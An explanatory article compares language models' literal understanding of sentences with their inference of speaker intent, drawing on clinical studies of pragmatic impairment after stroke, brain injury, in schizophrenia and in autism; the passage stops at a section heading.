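# Literal Competence and Intent Inference: Language Models Compared with Clinical Pragmatic Impairment

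## What is the difference between understanding a sentence and understanding the speaker?

Pragmatics is the use of context to understand and convey meaning, and the study of that use. A person who knows every word in a sentence, and how the words fit together, may still not know why somebody said it. Most adults infer the reason from context without noticing. Some people find this difficult even though their vocabulary and grammar are good, and clinicians call this difficulty pragmatic impairment. They have described it after brain injury, in schizophrenia, and in autism, though researchers disagree about whether "impairment" is the right word in the case of autism.

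Large language models are programs that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Developers then usually train them further to follow instructions. The models write fluent, grammatical prose, but this doesn't show whether they also understand what the people writing to them want. Literal competence is the ability to understand what words and sentences mean by the rules of the language alone. Intent inference is working out what a speaker wants to convey or get done, beyond the literal meaning of the sentence.

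### One sentence, several meanings

Take the sentence "It's cold in here". Its literal meaning hardly varies: the temperature is low in the place where the speaker is.

Suppose two visitors walk into an old church and one of them says the sentence as a comment. The listener needs to know the words and the place "here" refers to, and needs to see no sign that the speaker wants anything more.

Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here" to a host sitting next to a heater that is off. The guest is probably hinting that they want the heater on, although they haven't explicitly mentioned it or asked for anything. Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, list what a listener may have to draw on to understand such a remark: what people do about cold, whether there is a heater or a blanket at hand, what the two have already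 said to each other, and which of them is the host. The speaker's knowledge matters too. If the guest knows that the heater is broken, the same words are more likely a complaint.

In a third case, the air conditioning has failed in August and a colleague, fanning herself with a folder, says ironically, "It's cold in here". The listener has to know that the room is hot, that the speaker knows it too, and that she expects the listener to see that she cannot mean it. A man who says the same words over the telephone from the same hot room to put off a visitor is lying, because he does not expect the visitor to see that he cannot mean it. Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore (2018) say in *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap* that a deceitful statement conflicts with what the speaker privately knows, while an ironic one also conflicts with what speaker and listener both know.

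No amount of literal competence will separate these cases, because the sentence is the same in all of them.

### Implicature

The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study systematically how a speaker's meaning can differ from the meaning of the sentence. He coined the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In the standard example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives it, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Barb conveys that she is not going, although she does not say so and her sentence does not mean that.

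Grice explained such cases by a cooperative principle, that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. His four maxims under this principle are that speakers should not convey what they believe is false or unjustified (Quality), and should be as informative as the occasion requires (Quantity), relevant (Relation), and clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

From these, Alan can work out Barb's answer. Taken only as a report about her day, her remark does not answer his question. But he has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, and she would be cooperating if she believed that work will keep her from the party. She knows he can see this and does nothing to stop him from thinking it, so he concludes that she means no. Few people go through these steps consciously; recognising an implicature is usually automatic and effortless.

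This kind of implicature depends on context. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing today, the same four words would have conveyed that she was going to work. Barb can also add "But I might be able to leave early", which cancels the implicature without contradicting what she said.

Other implicatures accompany a particular wording across a wide range of contexts. People who say "Some athletes smoke" commonly convey that not all athletes do. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" sit on a scale of strength. Bosco and colleagues point out that a listener can apparently get from "some of the pictures are birds" to "not all of them are" without assuming anything about anyone's mental states. A good score on scalar items may reflect knowledge of how English speakers use "some", so it is weaker evidence of intent inference than a good score on Barb's reply would be.

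Grice's theory faces serious objections that bear on what a listener must be able to do. First, the maxims predict implicatures that do not occur. If "some" conveys "not all" because the speaker chose not to make the stronger statement, it should also convey "not several", but it does not. Second, the maxims do not determine what the speaker means. An obviously false remark may alert the listener that the speaker means something else, but it leaves open what that is, and even whether the remark is irony or metaphor. Third, speakers can convey implicatures without cooperating. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank and answers "I took my mother to the hospital that day" conveys a denial, even to a prosecutor who assumes that he wants to mislead. The maxims therefore seem to describe implicatures better than they generate them. A listener who knew all four maxims would still need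 knowledge of the situation and the speaker to arrive at the right meaning.

### Indirect requests

People make many of their requests indirectly. Trott and Bergen report that in a 1981 study by Gibbs, over 80% of the requests participants produced were indirect in some way. The classic account is the philosopher John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979). It starts with the simplest case, in which a speaker means exactly and literally what he says, then turns to hints, irony and metaphor, where the speaker's meaning differs from the sentence's meaning. In one important class of cases, the speaker means what he says but also means something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" makes a request by stating what he wants.

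A conventional indirect request is phrased as a stock question, such as "Can you close the door?", which literally asks about the listener's ability. Asking about ability has become a standard way to make a request because a request makes sense only if the listener can carry it out. (Searle's class is wider and includes statements with a set pattern, such as "I would like you to shut the door".) The wording names the action, so a listener who knows the convention has little left to infer. Trott and Bergen compare these forms to idioms.

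A hint has no standard wording and does not name the action the speaker wants. "It's cold in here" could be a request to shut a window, switch on a heater or fetch a blanket, and listeners can tell it is a request only from the context. Trott and Bergen review experiments in which people read hints more slowly than conventional requests. People's pupils also widened more when a sentence was used as a hint than when the same kind of sentence was a plain statement, which is a common sign of mental effort.

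Not every linguist accepts the division. In *Indirectness*, Ruytenbeek (2024) argues that mentioning an unpleasant state of affairs is itself a conventional way to get someone to change it, so "It's cold in here" follows a convention too. He may well be right about the general strategy, but the listener still has to infer what to do from the remark about the cold, whereas "Can you close the door?" names the action.

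### Irony, metaphor and faux pas

In irony, a speaker says something they plainly do not believe in order to convey an attitude to it. Sarcasm is irony that mocks. On Searle's account, as Ruytenbeek explains it, a speaker who makes an indirect request also performs the literal act, whereas an ironic speaker means something different from the literal content. A request can be both indirect and ironic, as when someone asks a noisy neighbour "Could you make any more noise?" to get them to be quiet.

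A listener who takes a hint about a cold room literally misses the request but still correctly believes that the speaker finds the room cold. Taking irony literally leaves the listener with a false belief, often close to the opposite of what the speaker thinks. Someone who took the noisy-neighbour question as a sincere request, for example, would turn the music up.

In metaphor, a speaker describes one thing as another to highlight a likeness. Searle gives the examples "Sally is a block of ice", which most people interpret easily, and "Sally is a prime number between 17 and 23", which they can recognise as a metaphor without knowing what it means. Some metaphors become conventional, as when "virus" was first applied to computers as a figure of speech and then became one of the word's meanings. A listener can understand a familiar metaphor from memory, as with a conventional request, so success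 with familiar metaphors is weak evidence of intent inference, and new metaphors are a better test.

A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker does not know, or has forgotten, something important. For example, a woman tells a colleague that the morning's lecture was dreadful, unaware that the colleague's husband gave it. She means just what she says, but to see what went wrong, an onlooker has to understand both what she did not know and how the remark felt to the colleague.

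### Theory of mind

All but the plainest of these cases involve thinking about what another person knows or wants. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Psychologists distinguish two levels. First-order theory of mind concerns what someone believes about the world. In the usual test, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the participant says where the absent character thinks it is. Second-order theory of mind concerns beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Irony appears to require second-order theory of mind, because the ironic speaker relies on a belief about what the listener already knows.

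Trott and Bergen directly tested the link between theory of mind and understanding hints. Participants read eight short stories, each of which included an obstacle, such as a broken heater, and ended in a possible hint, such as "It's cold in here". Participants always knew about the obstacle, and the experimenters varied only whether the speaker had been present to learn of it. Participants then chose between two paraphrases of the hint, an explicit request or a literal reading such as a complaint. Their choices depended on what the speaker could have known, and in a second experiment this effect was stronger in people with better theory of mind. Both effects appeared again in a third experiment that used other measures of interpretation. This is good evidence that adults use a speaker's beliefs to interpret hints, but it does not show that they always do, and the stories made the relevant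 belief unusually easy to notice.

Bosco and colleagues argue that pragmatics and theory of mind overlap but are not the same. Some of their evidence comes from children. One study found that children begin to distinguish lies from jokes at around seven, after they acquire second-order theory of mind, which fits the idea that understanding irony depends on it. But another found that first-order theory of mind helped explain how well children handled deceit, but not irony, and that second-order theory of mind explained neither.

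Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. The Strange Stories, a widely used test of advanced theory of mind, has 24 short stories of twelve types. Bosco and colleagues would count four of those types, including irony, as pragmatic tasks. Finding that theory of mind correlates with understanding irony shows very little if the theory of mind test itself includes irony items.

### Formal and functional competence

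The most influential division of this kind for language models comes from cognitive science. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023; journal version 2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, such as knowing that "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" and not "is", despite the singular noun next to the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. They discuss four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning.

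They base the division on the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's mental states. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that typically follows a stroke, can still play chess and manage complex social situations.

Literal competence is mostly part of formal competence, in which Mahowald and colleagues also include word meanings and how sentences combine them. They divide pragmatics between formal and functional competence because some of it may rely on the language network. Inferring what a speaker intends is a form of social reasoning, which falls under functional competence. Functional competence also includes unrelated skills such as arithmetic, so a model's failure at long multiplication is not evidence of how it interprets hints.

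Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English but were uneven in functional competence. On pragmatics, they reported strong results for metaphors and polite deceits and weaker ones for sarcasm and jokes. They covered models up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so their conclusion is not evidence about the models of late 2026. They also did not claim that functional competence was out of reach for a system that learns from text. The distinction between formal and functional competence does not depend on how any particular model scored.

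*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether separate mechanisms within a model serve formal and functional competence. A gap in performance does not answer this question, because a model could do well on one and badly on the other even if the same mechanisms served both.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long dealt with a similar problem, because they too see only the scores and have to reason back to the abilities. A dissociation is a pattern in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double form in 1955. In an invented example with two patients and two tasks it looks like this:

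| | Task 1: what does the sentence literally mean? | Task 2: what does the speaker want? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | normal | impaired |
| Patient B | impaired | normal |

Patient A alone shows a single dissociation, which does not establish that the injury damaged a separate ability for intent inference. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, notes that one task may be easier than the other. If Task 2 demands more attention or memory, any general loss of mental resources will affect performance on that task first. Chance can also produce a gap between two scores.

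Patient B greatly weakens this explanation, because if Task 2 were merely harder, nobody should pass it and fail Task 1. When both patterns occur, the simplest account is that the tasks rely on at least partly separate abilities and that each patient has lost a different one. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, stresses that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Researchers have known for decades that artificial neural networks can produce double dissociations without having separate components. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) repeats this point against the older reading. The warning is especially relevant to language models because they are themselves neural networks.

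Applying this method to models raises two further difficulties. First, as Davies sets out, the inference from patients assumes that all healthy minds share one basic design and that injury only removes parts of it, but two models from different companies are not damaged copies of one healthy original. Second, a model that receives only text cannot realistically be expected to show Patient B's pattern. Some people with aphasia who cannot understand sentences can still show through gestures and actions that they grasp other people's intentions, but such a model has only text to work with. A comparison of its literal competence with its intent inference can therefore realistically be expected to show at most Patient A's pattern, which is weaker evidence. A double dissociation remains possible between two kinds of intent inference, such as understanding irony and understanding hints.

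The first question to settle is whether language models show such a split, with literal competence intact and intent inference lagging. The clinical patterns give something to compare them with. The second, more practical question is whether a model that fails at irony or hints will also misread the standing instructions it gets from its operators, the companies and developers who deploy it, because those instructions leave a good deal unsaid. The third is which of the methods clinicians use to test people can also be used on models.

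## How do brain injury and schizophrenia affect the understanding of what speakers mean?

Clinicians developed the idea of pragmatic impairment largely from observing people with strokes in the right half of the brain. In most people the left half handles most of grammar and word meaning, and damage there often causes aphasia. Patients with right-hemisphere strokes still spoke in well-formed sentences, but many lost track of conversations, missed jokes or took figures of speech literally. Gutiérrez Cisneros, Foucart and Brunellière (2026), in *Neuropragmatics*, describe the theory that grew out of these observations, in which the left hemisphere handles the structure of language and the right hemisphere handles its interpretation.

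That division proved too simple, as researchers have since found pragmatic difficulties in many other conditions, including dyslexia and multiple sclerosis. Gutiérrez Cisneros and colleagues give prevalence figures of 40% to 80% across the conditions they cover.

### Seven conditions on one test

The broadest comparison so far is *Ten years of using the APACS test* (Frau, Bosia and colleagues, 2025), which analyses together ten years of studies with 454 participants. All the studies used the APACS, a test of pragmatic ability with separate scores for producing and understanding language. The seven clinical groups were right-hemisphere stroke, traumatic brain injury, schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, dyslexia and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease of the nerve cells that control movement).

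All seven groups understood less than healthy controls did, and the schizophrenia group had the most severe difficulties. Only four groups fell below the controls on production: Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, right-hemisphere stroke and traumatic brain injury. The schizophrenia group was not one of them, but the introduction to *Pragmatics, Theory of Mind and executive functions in schizophrenia* lists storytelling and conversation among the production problems reported in schizophrenia.

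Frau and colleagues also tested their participants' theory of mind, which was associated with comprehension but not with production. Across the whole sample, the association with comprehension was only moderate. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, report that it was stronger in schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and negligible in some other groups. Frau and colleagues conclude that pragmatic impairment is distinct from a deficit in social cognition, and that clinicians should assess it separately.

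The seven conditions have strikingly little in common. Dyslexia is mainly a difficulty with reading, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. If both lower scores on a test of pragmatic comprehension, then a low total score is poor evidence of its cause. The pattern of scores across tasks is more informative. In *Pragmatic Language Disorder in Parkinson's Disease*, for example, patients had trouble with stories and humour on the APACS but understood figurative language normally.

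### Right-hemisphere stroke

Ferré, Ska and colleagues (2011), in *Clinical Focus on Prosodic, Discursive and Pragmatic Treatment*, report estimates that between 50% and 78% of people who have a right-hemisphere stroke develop a communication problem. They suggest that the range partly reflects how long after the stroke researchers tested people and how sensitive their tests were. Patients with these problems tend to prefer literal readings. Some struggle with new metaphors and with indirect requests that have no conventional form, and some have trouble with humour, especially after damage to the frontal lobe.

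Stroke patients' profiles also differ. Ferré and colleagues describe a study of 112 patients from three countries that found four groups. One group had trouble mainly with prosody (the melody and stress of speech), and another had trouble only with conversation. A third had mild to moderate difficulties with stories, word meaning and emotional tone of voice, but conversed normally. The fourth had more severe difficulties in all of these areas. Age, education, and the type and site of the stroke did not seem to explain which group a patient belonged to.

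Tsolakopoulos, Kasselimis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Pragmatic Deficits in Relation to Theory of Mind and Executive Functions*, give scores for individual patients. They tested 25 Greek speakers at least six months after a single right-hemisphere stroke, and 37 healthy controls. One pragmatic test asked participants to interpret 26 metaphors, such as "The mother is an angel". The other had 20 short scenes, half of which contained an indirect request. In one scene, Maria enters an office, sees that the window is closed and says "It's hot in here!" as a hint. The participant decides whether she is describing the temperature or wants someone to open the window.

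As a group, the patients did worse on both tests. Converting the published test statistics gives an effect size *r* of about 0.49 for indirect requests and 0.42 for metaphors, where 0.3 conventionally counts as medium and 0.5 as large. But ten of the 25 patients performed normally on both tests. Twelve fell below the cut-off on metaphors and six on indirect requests, including only three who did so on both.

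Nine patients had trouble with metaphors alone and three with indirect requests alone. This has the form of a double dissociation between two kinds of intent inference, tested in the same people, but it is fragile. The six patients who fell below the cut-off on indirect requests still earned 70% to 80% of the points, and patients who earned 90% passed. Somebody who always chose the literal reading would have earned about half the points, because half of the scenes called for it. The six patients therefore still understood some hints but missed more than healthy people do, and one or two more correct answers could have moved some of them into the normal range.

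Gutiérrez Cisneros and colleagues, by contrast, state that patients with right-hemisphere damage can understand indirect requests, unlike patients with traumatic brain injury or schizophrenia. The difference between conventional requests and hints may explain much of the disagreement. The difficulties that Ferré and colleagues describe concern unconventional requests, and the published example from the Greek test is a hint. A patient could easily understand "Can you close the door?" but miss the request in some remarks about hot rooms. Even on the Greek test, 19 of the 25 patients scored in the normal range for indirect requests, so the two accounts disagree less than they first appear to.

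### Traumatic brain injury

A stroke damages the area that one blood vessel supplies, while a blow to the head often causes more scattered damage. Gutiérrez Cisneros and colleagues list indirect requests and irony among the difficulties that follow traumatic brain injury. The review *Neuroimaging and Psychometric Assessment of Mild Cognitive Impairment After Traumatic Brain Injury* adds humour and describes problems with every type of sarcasm. According to the same review, theory of mind problems can last about three years after the injury. In one group of patients with injuries of mixed severity, severity made no difference to these problems.

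In that review, some patients reported a faux pas in stories where nobody had said anything wrong, apparently because they were unsure. This is unexpected, because a person who simply failed to think about other people's feelings would report too few faux pas, not too many. Without these control stories, a patient could score well on a faux pas test by reporting one in every story.

### Schizophrenia

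Schizophrenia is a psychiatric illness whose symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Bosco and colleagues review studies in which people with schizophrenia had trouble with indirect requests, irony, metaphors, idioms, deceit and violations of Grice's maxims. In *Multimodal assessment of communicative-pragmatic features in schizophrenia*, a machine learning analysis, irony and the use of Grice's maxims were among the features that best distinguished patients from healthy people.

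Li, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic Ability Deficit in Schizophrenia and Associated Theory of Mind*, studied how well irony was understood by 42 hospital patients who had had schizophrenia for five years or less, and by 42 controls matched for age, sex and education. An experimenter read out ten short scenes that ended in an ironic remark and ten that involved physical cause and effect. The two sets had sentences of similar length and grammatical complexity. Participants answered one question about each scene.

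The patients answered 7.21 of the ten irony questions correctly on average and the controls 9.12, a large gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly on the control questions. The patients could therefore follow a short spoken story, remember it and answer a question about it, and their extra errors came when the answer depended on what a speaker meant. This is close to the single dissociation between literal competence and intent inference, although irony may simply be harder to understand than cause and effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they gave no intelligence test, so they cannot rule out a difference in general ability. Most of the patients were taking antipsychotic medication, which may also have affected their scores.

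Patients with better pragmatic ability appear to communicate more effectively in daily life, according to earlier findings cited in *The Ability of Patients With Schizophrenia*, a study of sincere, deceitful and ironic communication.

### The reverse case: aphasia

The evidence so far comes from people who understand sentences but miss what speakers mean by them. A double dissociation also requires people with the opposite pattern, and people with severe aphasia are the obvious candidates.

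*Evidence for cognition without grammar from causal reasoning and "theory of mind" in an agrammatic aphasic patient* (Varley and Siegal, 2000) describes a man whose aphasia had left him with very little grammar but who still passed tests of theory of mind and causal reasoning. In *Communicating without a functioning language system* (Willems et al., 2011), four people with severe aphasia played a communication game without words. They could both signal a message to a partner through their moves and work out what the partner's moves meant.

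Together, these patients and the right-hemisphere patients very nearly show a true double dissociation between grammar and theory of mind. In one of the theory of mind tests that Tsolakopoulos and colleagues used, viewers watch two animated triangles move about and say whether, for instance, one is mocking the other. The films contain no speech, and the right-hemisphere patients were much worse than controls at classifying them. So some people with largely intact language do badly on a theory of mind test with little verbal content, and at least one person with hardly any grammar does well on theory of mind. However, the two groups did not take the same tests, and the evidence that theory of mind can survive the loss of grammar comes from very few people.

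These studies do not show a strict double dissociation between literal competence and the understanding of speakers. The right-hemisphere patients had to interpret sentences, while the patients with aphasia interpreted moves in a game. A strict double dissociation would require patients who understand ironic sentences normally without understanding the sentences themselves, which is impossible. The aphasia studies still show that people can work out what somebody is trying to communicate, and make their own intentions clear, without a working grammar. That makes it hard to argue that intent inference is just a more demanding use of the same linguistic ability.

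The evidence that patients' language is otherwise normal also has limits. Some of the Greek stroke patients scored low on naming and on understanding complex instructions. Two neuropsychologists examined the patients and attributed these scores to problems with memory or executive function rather than language. They may well have been right, but calling these patients' language normal depends partly on clinical judgment.

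### Loss of theory of mind

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why people with intact grammar miss what speakers mean. The oldest explanation in the schizophrenia literature is that these people have lost some of their theory of mind. A listener who cannot track what Maria wants will not understand why she mentions the heat.

Two studies link patients' understanding of indirect meaning to their ability to infer mental states. In the Greek stroke study, patients who were better at classifying the triangle films were also better at understanding indirect requests, after adjusting for education (standardised coefficient 0.51). In the study by Li and colleagues, patients' irony scores correlated with their scores on second-order false-belief stories (*r* = 0.45) and with their ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes (*r* = 0.43).

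But if loss of theory of mind were the whole explanation, the two impairments should occur together, and often they do not. The figures that Tsolakopoulos and colleagues report for their 25 stroke patients give the following counts:

| | Pragmatic deficit | No pragmatic deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind deficit | 11 | 5 |
| No theory of mind deficit | 4 | 5 |
| Executive deficit | 14 | 6 |
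| No executive deficit | 1 | 4 |

Five patients had a theory of mind deficit but normal pragmatic scores, and four had a pragmatic deficit but normal theory of mind scores. One patient scored at or near the maximum on indirect requests despite failing the part of each theory of mind test that concerns beliefs and intentions. General knowledge may be enough to interpret some of these requests. For example, a patient who knows what people do about hot rooms may choose the right answer when someone complains of the heat and the window is closed.

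Bosco and colleagues find the same separation between pragmatic ability and theory of mind in larger groups. In two studies of schizophrenia, a significant share of patients had a pragmatic impairment but no sign of a theory of mind deficit. Other studies found theory of mind deficits without pragmatic impairment in people with bulimia nervosa, people with alcoholism and people who injure themselves.

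Results also conflict for particular kinds of language. In one study of schizophrenia that Bosco and colleagues review, theory of mind predicted the understanding of irony but not of metaphor. A similar study found the opposite, and in a third, theory of mind was related to indirect requests and familiar metaphors but not to new metaphors. Much of the older evidence is even weaker because researchers measured theory of mind with hints or irony.

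In Li and colleagues' study, patients passed an average of only 1.62 of the four second-order false-belief questions (about 40%), compared with 3.86 for controls, yet they understood about 72% of the ironic remarks. If every ironic remark required the kind of second-order reasoning these questions test, the patients should have done far worse on irony. The comparison is rough because the two tests are not equally difficult, but it suggests that listeners can often recognise irony in an easier way, such as by noticing that a remark cannot be true.

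Brain imaging supports a similar view. Bambini and Lecce note that imaging studies link pragmatics and theory of mind more consistently than behavioural studies do, but one imaging study in their collection, *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind*, found that the two rely on partly separate brain networks. That paper also describes a proposal that a listener's need for theory of mind depends on the situation, so no category such as "irony" or "metaphor" always or never requires it. This would explain why clinical studies that use different stories disagree, but it also makes the proposal harder to refute.

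### Weak inhibition of the literal reading

The second explanation concerns executive functions, the mental skills that control attention and behaviour. They include inhibition (holding back an automatic response), updating (replacing old information in memory with new) and shifting between tasks. If the literal meaning of a sentence comes to mind first, a listener with weak inhibition may be unable to set it aside.

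Li and colleagues measured inhibition with a version of the Stroop task. Participants saw a row of identical digits, such as 222 or 44, and had to say how many digits there were while ignoring their value. The measure of inhibition was how much longer they took when the count and the value conflicted. Among the patients, longer delays went with lower irony scores (*r* = −0.71), and no other measure correlated as strongly with irony scores.

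Li and colleagues then entered the measures into a regression in steps. Age and education explained 10.2% of the variance in the patients' irony scores. Adding inhibition and updating explained a further 29.9%, and adding the two theory of mind measures a further 9.2%. The order of the steps partly produces the threefold difference between the last two figures, so it doesn't show that inhibition matters three times as much as theory of mind. The patients' inhibition and false-belief scores were correlated (*r* = −0.53), and the regression credits any variance they both explain to the measure entered first. In the simple correlations, inhibition was still more strongly related to irony scores than theory of mind was, but by a smaller margin. Theory of mind also explained some variance when added after inhibition, so on these data both contribute.

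The healthy controls showed a similar pattern, with 31.2% for the executive step and 7.1% for theory of mind. This suggests that inhibition helps anyone who takes this irony test, but it does not show that schizophrenia makes people miss irony by weakening their inhibition. People who respond slowly in general also tend to show longer delays on the inhibition measure, so some of the correlation may reflect overall slowness.

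The stroke data offer limited support for Tsolakopoulos and colleagues' claim that inhibition has a pivotal role in understanding metaphors. In their final regression, only education, not the Stroop test of inhibition, predicted metaphor scores. Seven patients also did not fit the claim. Two had impaired inhibition but normal scores on both pragmatic tests, and five had trouble with metaphors despite normal inhibition. Four of these five were slow to switch between tasks, which would fit Ferré and colleagues' discussion of an alternative explanation, that patients lack the mental flexibility to revise their first interpretation. However, Li and colleagues found no link between task switching and irony in their patients.

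In the table above, pragmatic deficits are somewhat more closely associated with executive deficits than with theory of mind deficits. Of the 20 patients with an executive deficit, 14 had a pragmatic deficit, compared with one of the five without. This isn't strong evidence, because patients were counted as having an executive deficit if they failed any one of five measures, and with only 25 patients chance could easily produce such a difference. Chance could also explain the finding that Tsolakopoulos and colleagues emphasise most, that no patient had a pragmatic deficit alone, though one had only a borderline inhibition score besides. Since 23 of the 25 patients had a deficit in theory of mind or executive function, that result would have had about a 15% probability even if pragmatic deficits were distributed among patients at random.

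The inhibition account fits traumatic brain injury better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three measures of inhibition explained 36% of the variance in patients' pragmatic comprehension. But they also cite a study of schizophrenia in which difficulties with irony and metaphor were independent of inhibition.

A more basic limit of this explanation is that inhibition can remove a wrong reading but cannot supply the right one. Hints also do not require a listener to reject the literal meaning, because Maria really does think that the room is hot. So if inhibition matters, it should matter for irony and metaphor but much less for hints. The stroke study is consistent with the prediction about hints, since Tsolakopoulos and colleagues found no relation between executive functions and indirect requests. None of these studies tested the same patients on irony, hints and inhibition, which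 would be the obvious way to check the prediction.

### Poor integration of context

The third explanation is that patients understand each sentence but do not combine it with the rest of the situation. To understand Maria, a listener has to combine her remark with the closed window and the presence of colleagues who could open it. Someone who leaves out any of these will hear only a comment about the temperature, even if their theory of mind and inhibition are intact.

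This explanation fits the observation that started the field, since the same right-hemisphere patients who misread figures of speech often tell wandering stories and fail to draw out the main point of what they hear. Ferré and colleagues also report that more complex tasks worsen right-hemisphere patients' difficulties. The results for Parkinson's patients fit the explanation too. These patients had trouble with stories and jokes, which require the listener to connect several pieces of information, but not with figurative expressions, many of which are familiar enough to recall from memory.

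The four profiles among the 112 stroke patients are harder to explain. A general failure to integrate context should affect both stories and conversation, but one group had trouble only with conversation, and another had trouble with stories but not conversation. There might be several kinds of integration, but saying so comes close to restating the test results. None of the studies here measured integration separately from language, as the triangle films do for theory of mind and the Stroop task does for inhibition, so this account is plausible but largely untested.

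The three explanations are compatible, and different patients may have different problems. The evidence so far shows the clearest role for theory of mind in understanding hints, and for inhibition in understanding irony. Ferré and colleagues describe preliminary work by Lajoie, who concluded that in right-hemisphere stroke, an executive disorder makes a communication disorder more severe but does not cause it. *Cognitive pathways to communicative-pragmatic dysfunction in schizophrenia* (2026) studied 125 patients using a path model that combined executive function, theory of mind and a rating of autistic symptoms. The model accounted for only 34% of the variance in pragmatic comprehension and 17% in production.

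## Why do many autistic people understand indirect requests but find irony harder?

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose partly by how a person communicates. Some autistic people do not speak, while others have excellent grammar and vocabulary but still find conversation hard. The American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual lists difficulty with idioms, humour and metaphors as a sign. Many researchers attributed this difficulty to a weak theory of mind. They reasoned that someone who cannot work out what a speaker thinks will fall back on the literal meaning. If they were right, autistic people should have trouble with every meaning that depends on context.

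Later results contradict this. *Selective Pragmatic Impairment in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Deliens, Papastamou and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which autistic adults rejected the sentence "Some sparrows are birds" as often as non-autistic adults did, because they took "some" to mean "not all". Both groups also needed extra time to judge "Some jobs are jails" literally false, which suggests that they had already thought of the metaphorical meaning. *A distinction between linguistic- and social-pragmatics helps the precise characterisation* (Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos) cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies of figurative language, in which the gap between autistic and non-autistic children disappeared when the groups had the same level of language.

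### Four predictions

Researchers therefore began to ask which meanings autistic people find difficult. Deliens and colleagues compared four answers by what each predicts for conventional indirect requests, for requests without a conventional form, and for irony:

| View of autistic pragmatics | Conventional requests | Non-conventional requests | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that depends on context is hard | hard | hard | hard |
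| Only what comes with knowing the language is easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Only what people can work out from their own standpoint is easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Nothing is specifically hard | easy | easy | easy |

Chevallier and colleagues hold the view in the bottom row. They argue that autistic people can take a speaker's perspective but are less inclined to do so spontaneously. This weaker inclination should affect both requests and irony.

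### The same people on requests and irony

To decide between these views, Deliens and colleagues tested 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic French speakers aged 15 to 53, matched in pairs by age and gender. Average verbal IQ was 112 in the autistic group and 111 in the non-autistic group. Both tests were act-out tasks, in which people show their understanding through their actions, without explaining it or choosing a paraphrase.

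In the request task, participants heard 24 sentences while looking at a grid of coloured shapes with a "yes" and a "no" button below it. Some sentences were plain commands, such as "Move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle", and some were questions about where a shape was. The others began "Can you move the red circle…?" or "Is it possible to move the red circle…?" When the move was possible, participants could take these as questions and press "yes", or as requests and move the shape. French speakers mostly use the equivalent of "Can you" for requests and the equivalent of "Is it possible to" for questions.

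In the irony task, participants watched 36 short videos of two people at a table with two objects. In one, George's companion mentions that George likes football and dislikes basketball, then asks whether he would like to play with the basketball. George replies, "Yes, you know how much I like basketball!" Participants clicked on the object they thought he really wanted. In another version, George does like basketball and says the same sentence sincerely. A third of the replies were ironic. The clues to irony were the companion's remark about George's tastes, his tone of voice and his facial expression. The videos combined these clues differently so that participants could not rely on any one of them.

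Autistic participants moved the shape after "Can you" as often as non-autistic participants did. They also moved it readily after "Is it possible to", whereas non-autistic participants did so less often. Autistic participants took about 1.3 seconds longer over these moves than over plain commands, so interpreting the words as a request may have taken them some effort. Neither group spent much time looking at the "yes" and "no" buttons before moving a shape, which suggests that they did not consider the literal question first.

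The groups differed on irony. Autistic participants understood the sincere replies as well as the other group did, but they chose the right object after only about half of the ironic ones, and they looked at the wrong object for longer. The two groups did equally well on tests of inhibition, flexibility and planning, so weak inhibition does not seem to explain the difference, although it is closely related to irony scores in schizophrenia.

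This is the pattern in the third row of the table, but the evidence for its two halves is not equally good. The request task gave participants little opportunity to go wrong. Neither response was a mistake when the move was possible, the setting never changed, and each request named the action. Someone who simply moved a shape on hearing the word "move" would have looked like a person who understands requests. The greater readiness of autistic participants to move after "Is it possible to", which Deliens and colleagues could not explain, may reflect such a habit. (The results also leave out four autistic participants, one of whom did not understand the task.)

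The irony result is more solid because the replies had right answers and the sincere ones served as controls. But people guessing between two objects would also score about 50%. Deliens and colleagues reject guessing because the same people did well on sincere replies, but a person could be sure about those and still guess when a reply sounded odd. The average might also combine some people who understood nearly all the irony with others who understood hardly any. Irony may also simply be the harder task, since this is only a single dissociation and the non-autistic participants also found ironic replies harder than a sincere "no".

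### Linguistic and social pragmatics

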